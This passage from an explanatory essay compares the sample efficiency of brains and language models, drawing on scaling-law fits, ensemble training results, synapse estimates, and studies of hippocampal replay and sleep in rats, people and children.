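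One reply is that companies want a model that works reliably for millions of customers, including those with unusual requests, rather than one trained on as few examples as possible. Patel accepts that inefficient training can still be profitable, because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The amount of data a company uses is therefore not a measure of how much its system needs, as with the mileage of driverless cars.

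This reply works well for the repeated attempts, which mainly use computer time, but less well for the experts, whose time is expensive. Patel notes that the companies supplying this kind of data earn billions of dollars a year. If a model could reliably learn a skill from a handful of examples, AI companies would have a strong reason to stop paying for more.

But the essay bases its account of the experts' work partly on job advertisements, and it does not report how a model's performance changes with the number of examples. The hundreds of experts may also teach a much broader skill than one trainee learns. The evidence makes a large gap in lasting learning likely, but it does not show whether a model needs ten or a thousand times as many examples as a person.

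### Equal numbers of trials

Giving people and networks exactly the same examples is a more direct way to compare learning in the parameters. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in three features, each with two forms, which made eight bugs. Sorting by one feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two.

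Each person had 240 trials and was told the right answer after every one. For each person, the researchers trained a small network on the same bugs in the same order, changing its parameters once per trial. This is stricter than Qiu and Leong's comparison with children, in which the network went over the pictures 200 times.

The order of the bugs varied between groups. The table shows how many people and networks followed both the rule and its exceptions in a final test.

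| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions introduced gradually | 65% | 51% |
| Exceptions mixed in throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions gradually removed | 19% | 29% |

People and networks learned at a similar rate and made similar mistakes. Both tended to learn the simple rule first and apply it wrongly to the exceptions, and both did best when the exceptions were introduced gradually. In a second experiment, with 1,027 people, those who had first practiced a one-feature rule on other bugs benefited more from the gradual order than those who had practiced a rule that combined two features. The networks showed the same pattern.

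Some of the resemblance arises because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, amount of internal random noise and share of random answers to match people's average results. The similar learning curves are therefore less surprising, but they still show that ordinary training can keep up with people on the same number of trials.

However, the task is extremely simple. Someone could solve it by memorizing eight answers, and each bug appeared 30 times. Prior knowledge also helped people little, because nothing they knew about real insects could tell them which bugs were "good". With most skills that adults learn, prior knowledge helps more. A programmer learning a new language already understands loops, functions and error messages, so they can learn a new command from a single example. The experiment does not test whether a network can learn a command that quickly and still know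 it a month later.

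## Can the brain's number of synapses explain the gap?

Size probably explains only a small part of the gap. Recent language models train on roughly 60,000 to 140,000 times as many words as an adult has heard and read. Larger networks need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain probably has at least ten times as many synapses as the largest language models have parameters. But the best-known formula for predicting a language model's performance implies that even an infinitely large network would need only six to nine times less text than one whose size is well matched to its amount of training data.

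The main doubt is whether the formula applies to a learner with as many connections and as little data as the brain. Researchers recently trained unusually large networks on small amounts of text. This reduced the data needed by more than the formula suggests, but still by far too little to close the gap.

### Many connections and little time

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by common estimates, 100 to 150 trillion synapses. A person who lives to 70 has only about 2.2 billion seconds to learn. Geoffrey Hinton made this comparison in a 2014 Reddit question-and-answer session and concluded that people must learn mostly from raw perception, because nothing else provides enough information per second to set so many synapses.

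The leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their models. Estimates range from 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. The lower figure comes from *The data black hole at the center of AI*, and the higher is a rumored size for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, used in the essay replying to Byrnes. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 10 to 30 times as large as these models.

Brains and models differ much more in the ratio of size to data. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens for each of its 70 billion parameters. An adult with 100 trillion synapses who has encountered 200 million words has 500,000 synapses for each word.

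The essay replying to Byrnes suggests a reason for this. AI developers are mainly short of computation, so they divide it between a larger network and more text. Animals are short of data because their lifetimes are limited, but evolution could add synapses that used some extra energy. A very large network trained on little data would therefore be a poor use of a developer's computation, but it would suit an animal that has to learn within one lifetime.

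*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives direct evidence that size improves sample efficiency. Among models with between about a thousand and a billion parameters, the larger ones reached the same loss with less text. A model eight times as large needed only about five times as much text to benefit fully from its size.

### How much data could an infinite network save?

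A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and its amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, proposed the best-known one:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data.

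Adding parameters shrinks the size term but leaves the data term as it is. This makes it possible to calculate the most that size can save:

1. Call the size term divided by the data term r. The two terms together equal (1 + r) × B/D^β.
2. An infinite network has no size term. To reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, D′, its data term must equal that total, so B/D′^β = (1 + r) × B/D^β.
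3. Rearranging gives the saving: D/D′ = (1 + r)^(1/β).
4. The computation used in training is roughly proportional to N × D. When a developer splits it in the best way, a 1% increase in size lowers the loss as much as a 1% increase in data, which makes r equal to β/α.

With the original constants, r is 0.84 and the saving is 1.84^(1/0.285), or 8.5.

Researchers have since refitted the formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web text, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla data with another method. The savings in the table are calculated from the exponents in these three papers.

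| Fit | α | β | Most that size can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1-fold |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1-fold |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2-fold |

*The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds the saving to a factor of ten and argues that different constants would not change the conclusion. The constants would have to be very different to change it. If α and β were equal, the saving would be 2^(1/β), so a 10,000-fold saving would require both to be about 0.075.

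But many models do not have the best balance of size and data. The next table uses Besiroglu and colleagues' constants to estimate how much less text four real models would need if they were larger.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Saving with 100 trillion parameters | Saving with infinite parameters | Tokens the infinite network would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.5-fold | 2.8-fold | 110 billion |
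| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6.6-fold | 7.4-fold | 190 billion |
| Llama 3.1, largest | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 8.8-fold | 11-fold | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3.1, smallest | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 152-fold | 166-fold | 90 billion |

The smallest Llama has the largest saving because its network is too small to make good use of so much text. Its size term is 5.5 times its data term. The exact saving is uncertain, since the original constants give only 78-fold. Even with the larger saving, the infinite network would need 90 billion tokens, or about 68 billion words, which is 340 times an adult's total.

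But matching a model's loss is different from matching a person's understanding of language. The essay replying to Byrnes points out that even the language models of 2022 were better than people at predicting the next token. Low loss on web text also requires far more knowledge than any one person has. So an infinite network might need much less than 90 billion tokens to understand language as well as an adult does, but we can't use the formula to work out how much less.

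### Does the formula apply to something like a brain?

Hoffmann and colleagues' largest model had just over 16 billion parameters, and their smallest training run used 5 billion tokens. A brain with 100 trillion synapses is about 6,000 times as large as that model, and an adult's 200 million words amount to about a twentieth of the text in that run. Extrapolating this far is risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the computation used in the original runs.

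The formula also fits badly when a network is very large for its data. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these runs had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computation. The brain has far fewer tokens per synapse, about 0.000003 if we count only language.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found the same weakness in hundreds of newer runs. The formula's errors were largest where size and data were most out of balance. The researchers corrected this by raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, k:

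loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

On the largest runs in their own data, which they had kept out of the fitting, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

Even with this correction, size does not explain the gap. An infinite network reaches the same loss when the sum in the brackets is the same, so k cancels out and the saving is still (1 + r)^(1/β), although the fitted exponents change. Kaplan and colleagues' older formula has a similar form, with exponents inside the brackets of about 0.8 for size and 1 for data. By the same reasoning, it gives a saving of only 2.25-fold. Videau and colleagues also found that extra parameters generally help more when there is more data, so a learner with very little data would generally benefit less from them.

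A more serious problem is that all these formulas describe networks trained in roughly the usual way. A large network can memorize a small amount of text, so it needs different training to learn well from so little data. If the brain's learning method suits a huge network with little data, the brain's size could reduce the data it needs by much more than the formulas predict.

### Training large networks on little text

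Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best way to train on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. That is about 150 million words, somewhat fewer than an adult has encountered.

The usual methods soon stopped working. When the researchers repeated the text too many times or made the network too large, the loss on new text rose. This is called overfitting, and it happens when the network learns details of its training text that do not apply elsewhere. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

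Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero. This makes it harder for the network to memorize chance details of the text. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one, and with weight decay this strong, larger networks were consistently better.

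The researchers then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. They estimated the lowest loss each approach could reach and how much more text the standard approach would need to reach the same loss.

| Approach | Estimated lowest loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, with the best size and number of epochs | 3.75 | None |
| One network of unlimited size, with strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29-fold |
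| Unlimited networks of unlimited size, averaged | 3.17 | 5.17-fold |

The last two rows rely on extrapolation. The best single network that Kim and colleagues actually trained reduced the data needed by a factor of 2.09, and five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each together reduced it by a factor of 3.75.

One theory of why several networks beat one larger network is that text contains several clues to the same answer, and a single network tends to rely on one of them. Networks that start from different random numbers find different clues, so averaging their predictions uses more of them. Feigenbaum and colleagues' ensembles for Atari games also beat a single larger network.

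Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving stays about the same as the amount of text grows. If so, a fivefold saving on a small corpus would also be fivefold on a large one, and most of the gap would remain.

The method saved more when a model had already learned a lot. The researchers further trained Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematical text. Eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single network trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens. This fits the idea that priors and size work together, though some of the gain came from better training settings.

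Other methods can add to these savings. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that adding rephrased versions of the training documents lowered the best loss an ensemble could reach by at least 0.12, though the rephrasing model may have added some knowledge that was not in the originals.

### The Slowrun competition

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned this kind of research into an open competition. Entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text, which is about 75 million words, close to what an average American child hears by age 12. The model with the lowest loss on new text wins. The unlimited track allows up to 64 high-end chips for a week.

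The first entry, in February 2026, was a single network with 2.7 billion parameters and strong weight decay. In March, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had learned as much as an ordinary model would from a billion tokens, ten times the data the ensemble used.

In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the saving to 12.9-fold with a cheaper way of producing many different networks:

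1. Train a network in cycles of two epochs. Each cycle begins with large steps, which move the parameters to a new region, and ends with small steps, which let them settle. Save a copy at the end of each cycle.
2. After the first few cycles, train the network to match the previous copy's probabilities as well as to predict the text. If the previous copy gave "ducks" a probability of 30% and "geese" 20%, the network also learns that "geese" would have been a reasonable guess.
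3. Use a small amount of separate text to decide how much each copy should count, then average their predictions.

| Date | Approach | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26 | One network | 3.402 | |
| February 27 | Eight networks | 3.264 | |
| March 19 | Larger ensemble, with some layers used several times | 3.045 | About 10-fold |
| April 23 | More networks and several changes to their design | 3.001 | |
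| June | Copies saved from repeated cycles | 2.987 | 12.9-fold |

The June ensemble also averaged 66% on three tests of science and everyday physical knowledge. An ordinary model would need about 16 times as much text to score that well.

The June ensemble's saving comes from repetition as well as size, since its networks trained for a total of 960 epochs. This saving can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving, because their standard model already repeated its text and was the best size for it.

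These results show that the formula's limit of a six- to nine-fold saving does not apply to every way of training. But a 16-fold saving means matching a model trained on 1.6 billion tokens, and the Llama 3.1 models trained on more than 9,000 times that. Progress also slowed after March. The March ensemble still had about 2,000 times fewer parameters per token than an adult has synapses, so much larger networks, trained in the right way, might still save far more, though nobody has tested this.

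### Is one synapse worth one parameter?

Under the standard formula, the amount of text a brain-sized network would need depends only weakly on how many parameters each synapse counts as. If each of 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, the network would need 6.6 times less text than Chinchilla. The reduction is 4-fold if each synapse counts as a hundredth of a parameter, and 7.3-fold if each counts as a hundred parameters. The conversion would matter more if a better training method made increases in network size reduce data needs further.

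By one measure, synapses and language model parameters store similar amounts of information. Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny piece of a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They found that when two synapses linked the same two neurons on the same branch, and so had probably had the same history of activity, they were almost the same size, although synapses in general varied about 60-fold. The researchers calculated that a synapse could have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, enough to store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). John Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter.

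The brain can store information in which neurons connect, as well as in the strengths of their synapses. Its 86 billion neurons have about 7 × 10²¹ possible connections, and it uses roughly one in 70 million of them. Most of the others would join neurons that are far apart, but even nearby neurons are often not connected. Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues argued in 2004 that the brain could store a great deal by changing these connections. If an axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's signals, forms synapses at a quarter of the places where it could, the choice of places holds about 3 bits per synapse.

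A biological neuron may also compute more than an artificial one. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict the neuron's spikes to the nearest millisecond. Much of the complexity came from its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. When the researchers removed one kind of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

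The study does not show that each neuron is equivalent to a whole deep network. The essay replying to Byrnes points out that the study did not test how many neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network, and that number might also be large. Much of what a neuron does may also be irrelevant to its function. Engineers describe a transistor with a physical model that has 22 parameters, although in a computer it only has to switch on and off.

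Other differences let one parameter do the work of several synapses. A language model uses the same parameters at every position in a text, and a convolutional network uses the same ones everywhere in an image, but the brain needs separate synapses to detect an edge in each part of the visual field. According to the essay, this probably has little effect on the total, because the areas that do such work hold only a few percent of the brain's synapses.

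Byrnes thinks it is coherent but wrong to regard the brain as an enormous language model whose size explains its sample efficiency. Brains keep learning throughout life and use world models to plan, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. These differences are a reason to doubt that a language model with 100 trillion parameters would learn like a person, though size may still matter.

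### Children's synapses and other animals' brains

The number of synapses changes a great deal during childhood. Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues (2011) counted the small spines that carry most synapses on certain neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. Children had two to three times as many spines as adults, and the number kept falling into their twenties.

This pattern fits the idea that a large network is most useful while it has a lot to learn. In a comparable result for language models, Kim and colleagues trained a single network on text generated by an ensemble eight times its size, and the network kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. But pruning could also be a form of learning, where experience determines which connections survive. In that case, how the brain removes synapses may matter more than how many it starts with.

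Other animals show that a large number of neurons is not enough. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Its cortex has only about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in a person's. Long-finned pilot whales are a better test because they have more neurons than people in the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the whales have 37 billion there, about twice as many as a person.

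No known ability of pilot whales matches human language, so people must have some other advantage, such as different priors, different goals or a more useful upbringing. But this is weak evidence about sample efficiency, because nobody has measured how many examples a whale needs to learn something that matters to whales, and researchers do not know how a whale's number of synapses compares with a person's.

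Very small brains can also learn quickly. A honeybee has about a million neurons, yet it can learn to associate a smell with sugar after one or a few experiences. Bees have evolved to connect the scent of flowers with food, so their speed may come more from a strong prior than from a good general learning method. Either way, the bee does not need a large network to learn from so few examples.

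## Do replay and sleep multiply the brain's data?

Replay probably lets the brain learn several times as much from an experience, but not thousands of times as much. Rats' brains repeat recent experiences during sleep and rest, and people's brains seem to do the same. At the rates measured in rats, a child's brain could repeat everything the child heard that day roughly 4 to 17 times in a night's sleep, if it replayed nothing else. Language models also learn more by going over the same text again, but according to one fitted formula, the total benefit is at most about 16 times that of a single pass. By comparison, a recent language model is trained on about 100,000 times as many words as an adult has encountered.

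### Replay in rats

The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, contains neurons called place cells. Each one fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. If a rat runs through the spots where cells A, B and C fire in turn, the cells fire in that order, so researchers can work out the rat's path from the firing alone.

Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at a time in three rats as they slept, looked for food and slept again, for about 20 minutes each time. Cells that were most active in neighboring spots fired together while the rat was moving, and they fired together more often in the second sleep than in the first. Cells that were most active in separate spots showed no such increase. The effect was strongest during ripples, which are bursts of fast electrical activity lasting about a tenth of a second, and it fell by almost two thirds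 every 12 minutes during the second sleep.

Later experiments followed whole sequences of cells. A replay typically lasts 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and runs about 20 times as fast as the original experience, according to Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*. But Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*, found that many replays are no faster than a rat moves.

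Replays also differ from the original experience in other ways:

- Order: a rat that has just run past A, B and C may replay C, B, A. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, notes that this can happen after a single run along a new track.
- Place: a rat resting in one maze can replay a path through another one, which it may have visited on an earlier day.
- New routes: in a 2010 experiment by Anoopum Gupta and colleagues, some replays joined parts of a maze into a shortcut that the rats had never taken.

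Rats can even mentally go through paths in places they have seen but not visited. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015) let rats watch food arrive in a part of a maze that they had not visited. While the rats rested, their place cells fired in sequences that matched paths through that part. The researchers found no such sequences for a similar part without food.

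Replaying new routes could matter more for sample efficiency than repeating old ones exactly, because it lets an animal practice things it has not yet done, much as a program can practice inside a world model.

### What happens when researchers block ripples?

A computer can detect a ripple as it starts and cut it short with a small electrical pulse. In *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009), Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues did this while rats rested after training in an eight-arm maze. These rats took longer to learn where the food was than rats that received pulses outside ripples, and they consistently did worse. In *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010), each rat learned two mazes, and the researchers blocked ripples after training in only one. The rats learned the other maze faster.

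In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory* (2012), Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues blocked ripples in awake rats as they worked on a task. The rats got food for visiting the three arms of a W-shaped track in the order center, left, center, right. To do this, a rat must follow two rules: return to the center from either side arm, and from the center, go to the side arm it did not visit last.

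The eight control rats received either no pulses or pulses delayed by 0.15 to 0.2 seconds, so that they came after the ripple. The table gives the median number of trials each group needed to learn each rule, with the range in brackets, based on Jadhav and colleagues' results for each rat.

| Rule | Ripples blocked (6 rats) | Controls (8 rats) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the other side arm | 56 (46–197) | 18 (11–33) |
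| Return to the center | 29 (16–40) | 28 (20–39) |

Blocking ripples tripled the number of trials needed to learn one rule and made no difference to the other. One rat with blocked ripples never learned the harder rule, so the researchers counted its last trial instead, but this does not affect the median number of trials.

This experiment comes as close as any of these to measuring how much ripples improve sample efficiency, but part of the effect may come from helping rats use the rule rather than learn it. To choose the correct side arm, a rat has to remember where it has just been. Three control rats that already knew the task got worse at it when the researchers began to block their ripples.

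Other findings make the threefold figure uncertain. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) blocked awake ripples in different tasks and found no effect on how well rats remembered places (*Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*). Widloski and Foster (2025) found that some replays happen without ripples, so blocking ripples doesn't stop all replay (*Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*). But Ólafsdóttir and colleagues point out that the pulses might damage memories directly, which would make replay look more important than it is.

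Strengthening the process can improve memory. Nicolas Maingret and colleagues (2016) showed rats two objects too briefly for the rats to remember the objects' locations. When the researchers stimulated the rats' cortex just after each ripple during the sleep that followed, the rats remembered the locations.

### A fast store that teaches a slow one

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the best-known theory of what replay is for. They started from the problem that large changes to an artificial network's weights tend to overwrite what it learned earlier.

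In one of their examples, a network that knew facts about various plants and animals had to learn about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained it only on the penguin, it learned quickly but started to make mistakes about other animals. When they mixed the penguin with the old examples, it learned more slowly but kept its old knowledge.

They suggested that the brain avoids this problem by having two learning systems, which they called complementary:

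1. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and keeps it separate from other memories.
2. During rest and sleep, it reactivates the experience many times.
3. Each time, synapses in the neocortex change slightly.
4. The brain also reactivates older memories in between, so the new one does not overwrite them.

This would explain how the neocortex could acquire lasting knowledge from a single event even though it learns slowly. It would learn a little each time the event was replayed.

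Developers of language models avoid overwriting more simply, by shuffling the training text so that every subject keeps coming up. A child cannot shuffle a lifetime of experience in advance, so replay partly solves a problem that pretraining does not have. Replay would be more useful to a model that had to keep learning after pretraining.

Mixing in old memories also takes time that the brain could spend on new ones. Animals may need less of this mixing when they already know a lot about the subject. Dorothy Tse and colleagues (2007) taught rats where to find several flavors of food in an arena. The rats then learned the location of a new flavor in a single trial, and within two days they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember it. Their earlier knowledge acted as a prior, as Ben's list of codes did.

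### Which memories are worth replaying?

If time for replay is limited, it matters what the brain replays. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw (2018) worked out what an ideal learner would choose:

value of replaying a memory = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the learner would earn on each visit to a place by choosing better there after the replay. Need is how often the learner expects to visit that place, with later visits counting for less.

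Suppose replaying one memory would help a rat earn two more pellets each time it passes a junction, and the rat expects to pass that junction five more times. Ignoring the discount for later visits, the replay is worth 10 pellets. Replaying a second memory would earn the rat four more pellets at a junction it will pass only once, so it should start with the first memory.

The theory explains why replays run both backward and forward. When a rat finds unexpected food, it is most useful to learn about the step just before the food, then the step before that, so the replay runs backward. When the rat is about to set off, it will soon need the places just ahead, so the replay runs forward. Rats broadly follow this pattern, with many exceptions.

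Rats also replay familiar experiences less, as the theory would predict if the rats have little left to learn from them. In *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay* (Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor, 2023), rats ran 16 laps on one new track and one to eight laps on another. In the sleep that followed, they replayed the 16-lap track more often. They then spent about 15 minutes on each track, and in their next sleep they replayed the less familiar track more.

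However, the brain may not calculate any of these values. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* describes a model in which memories bring back other memories from similar contexts, and the model reproduces several of the same findings.

Choosing what to replay also helps machines. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues changed DQN, a program that learns to play Atari games, so that it more often replayed the moments where its predictions had been most wrong. The new version did better than the original on 41 of 49 games with the same amount of play.

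### Replay in people

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so most human studies look for patterns in the brain's magnetic signals, measured outside the head. Yunzhe Liu and colleagues (2019) taught people a rule for ordering pictures, then showed them new pictures in a scrambled order. While the people rested, the patterns for the new pictures appeared in their brain signals about 40 milliseconds apart, in the correct order, which the people had never seen. Like rats, people seem to reorganize experience as well as repeat it.

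Ethan Buch and colleagues (2021) had people repeatedly type a five-key sequence for ten seconds, rest for ten seconds, and start again. Early in training, the researchers detected about 25 replays per rest, each about 20 times as fast as the typing. People who replayed more also improved more from one round to the next. If typing the sequence takes one or two seconds, a person types it five to ten times per round, so the brain replayed it roughly two and a half to five times for each time the person typed it.

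Those repetitions may not have taught people much. Anwesha Das and colleagues (2024) compared people who took such breaks with people who practiced for the same time without them. The breaks improved performance during training, but the advantage disappeared within seconds once both groups typed under the same conditions. People also improved across breaks when they typed random sequences that never repeated. Replay of a trained sequence cannot explain that improvement.

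There is better evidence that sleep helps. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, a review from October 2026, describes recordings from electrodes inside people's brains. During sleep, groups of hippocampal neurons repeated sequences from the day at high speed, and stronger, more precise replay predicted better memory the next day.

Sleep also seems to help infants learn words. Manuela Friedrich and colleagues (2015) taught infants aged 9 to 16 months invented names for objects. Some names always went with the same object, while others went with several similar ones. The researchers used brain signals to test whether the infants expected a name to go with an object. About an hour and a half later, infants who had napped remembered the names of the individual objects and applied the category names to new examples, while infants who had stayed awake did neither.

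Naps may therefore help infants generalize from a few examples, which is a large part of learning from little data. But the researchers did not measure replay or how many more examples an infant would have needed without the nap.

### How many repetitions could an event get?

Huelin Gorriz and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate for rats. In the first 30 minutes of sleep, rats replayed the 16-lap track 0.031 times a second and the track with fewer laps 0.0185 times a second. The table converts these rates into repetitions per lap under three assumptions about how long replay continues. For the track with fewer laps, it uses 3.6 laps, the average across the five versions of the experiment.

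| How long replay continues | Repetitions per lap, 16 laps | Repetitions per lap, 3.6 laps |
|---|---|---|
| Fades as quickly as Wilson and McNaughton found | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 30 minutes at the measured rate | 3.5 | 9 |
| Eight hours at the measured rate | 56 | 148 |

The figure in the last row is probably too high because the replay rate fell during sleep, although some studies have found replay days after an experience. The detection methods also miss replays, because they rely on a tiny sample of the hippocampus's neurons.

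A new track was also the most interesting thing in the rats' day. A child has to learn from thousands of events, which compete for the same night, so it is more useful to ask how much experience fits into a night's replay:

1. Wilson and McNaughton's rats had a burst of activity about every 1.7 seconds during sleep. At that rate, eight hours contain about 17,000 bursts.
2. The bursts lasted 0.074 seconds on average. At 20 times normal speed, each could cover about 1.5 seconds of experience. A long replay of 0.3 seconds could cover 6 seconds.
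3. The night's total is therefore 7 to 28 hours of experience, or between half and almost twice a waking day of 15 hours.
4. A child who hears 18,400 words a day, the average from Frank's 2026 article, hears about 97 minutes of speech. If the brain replayed only speech, it could repeat all of it 4 to 17 times.

The human data give a similar total. If people kept up Buch and colleagues' rate of 25 replays in ten seconds for eight hours, and each replay covered one second of experience, they would replay 20 hours of experience in a night.

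The estimate is very uncertain, since nobody has measured how often a child's brain replays speech. It assumes that every burst contains a replay and that every replay is of speech, and both assumptions raise the number. It could still be too low, because it leaves out replay during the day, and Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe signs that parts of the cortex sometimes replay experiences without the hippocampus. Even if these extra replays raised the total tenfold, each word would get fewer than 200 repetitions.

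### What repetition does for machines

How much a learner gains from each repetition matters more than the number of repetitions, and this gain is easier to measure in machines. DQN kept its last million frames in a replay buffer and trained on random samples from it. In DeepMind's own comparison, it scored 317 on Breakout with the buffer and 10 without it, and 1,089 on Space Invaders with the buffer and 373 without it. Part of the benefit came from mixing old and new frames, as in McClelland and colleagues' theory, and not just from repetition.

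For language models, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, measured what happens when a model goes over its text several times. They fitted a formula in which every repeat is worth a little less than the one before:

useful data = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

U is the amount of distinct text, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. For a model that trains on 100 million tokens, the formula gives these results:

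| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 4 | 400 million | 370 million |
| 10 | 1 billion | 780 million |
| 40 | 4 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.6 billion |

Four epochs are therefore worth nearly as much as four times the text, but no amount of repetition is worth more than about 16 times the text. Even these estimates may be optimistic. Kim and colleagues point out that the formula assumes repetition never does harm, and that it was fitted without most of the runs in which it did. In their own experiments, a single network did best with 8 or 16 epochs, even with well-chosen training settings.

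A model can also write new text based on what it has read, which resembles a rat's replay of routes it has never taken. The essay replying to Byrnes describes synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a 2025 method by Zitong Yang and colleagues:

1. Find pairs of documents in the training text that are about similar things.
2. Train a model to write one document of each pair when given the other.
3. Use that model to write new documents based on the whole collection.
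4. Train the final model on a mixture of the real and invented documents.

The invented documents keep the original's subject but change the angle or style. Models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, did better with this method than with plain repetition. The method produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much distinct text.

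If scores rise by the same amount each time the text doubles, 60% of the gain from 20 times as much text is the gain from about six times as much (20^0.6). The multiple is six rather than 12 (60% of 20) because each additional document usually helps less than the one before.

Combining repetition with other methods has not gone much further. The best Slowrun ensemble reduced the text needed 12.9-fold, partly by using many networks.

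If the brain gained the full 16-fold benefit from replay, a 100,000-fold gap would shrink to about 6,000-fold. Brains might learn more from each repetition than today's models do, but that advantage would come from how they learn from repetition rather than from the number of repetitions.

### Children with a damaged hippocampus

If replay that starts in the hippocampus were essential for learning language from little data, children with a badly damaged hippocampus should struggle to learn to talk. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997) described three young people, Beth, Jon and Kate, who had each lost roughly half of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain after an illness or a lack of oxygen. Beth was injured around birth, Jon by about age four and Kate at nine.

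Their memory for everyday life was so poor that they could not give a reliable account of their day, remember appointments or find their way around familiar places. This condition is called developmental amnesia. Yet all three went to ordinary schools, and their speech, reading and knowledge of facts were in the average or low-average range.

Beth's case is the most informative, because her injury came before she had learned any words. The researchers tested her at 14. If the damage had made her ten times less sample efficient, by then she would have learned only as much as another child learns in about 17 months.

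This is good evidence against a very large role for the hippocampus in language learning, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The remaining tissue may have produced some replay, and the cortex may replay some experiences by itself. The cortex around the hippocampus was also largely intact in these three people.

They may also have needed more repetition than other children. When John Gardiner and colleagues (2008) taught Jon new facts, he learned some of them but forgot more between sessions than other people did. Common words and important facts come up so often in ordinary life that a child could make up for a moderate loss of this kind.

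### Does replayed experience count as data?

Sample efficiency, as defined at the start, counts the data a learner receives. By that definition, replay makes a learner more sample efficient, because it improves performance from the same experience.

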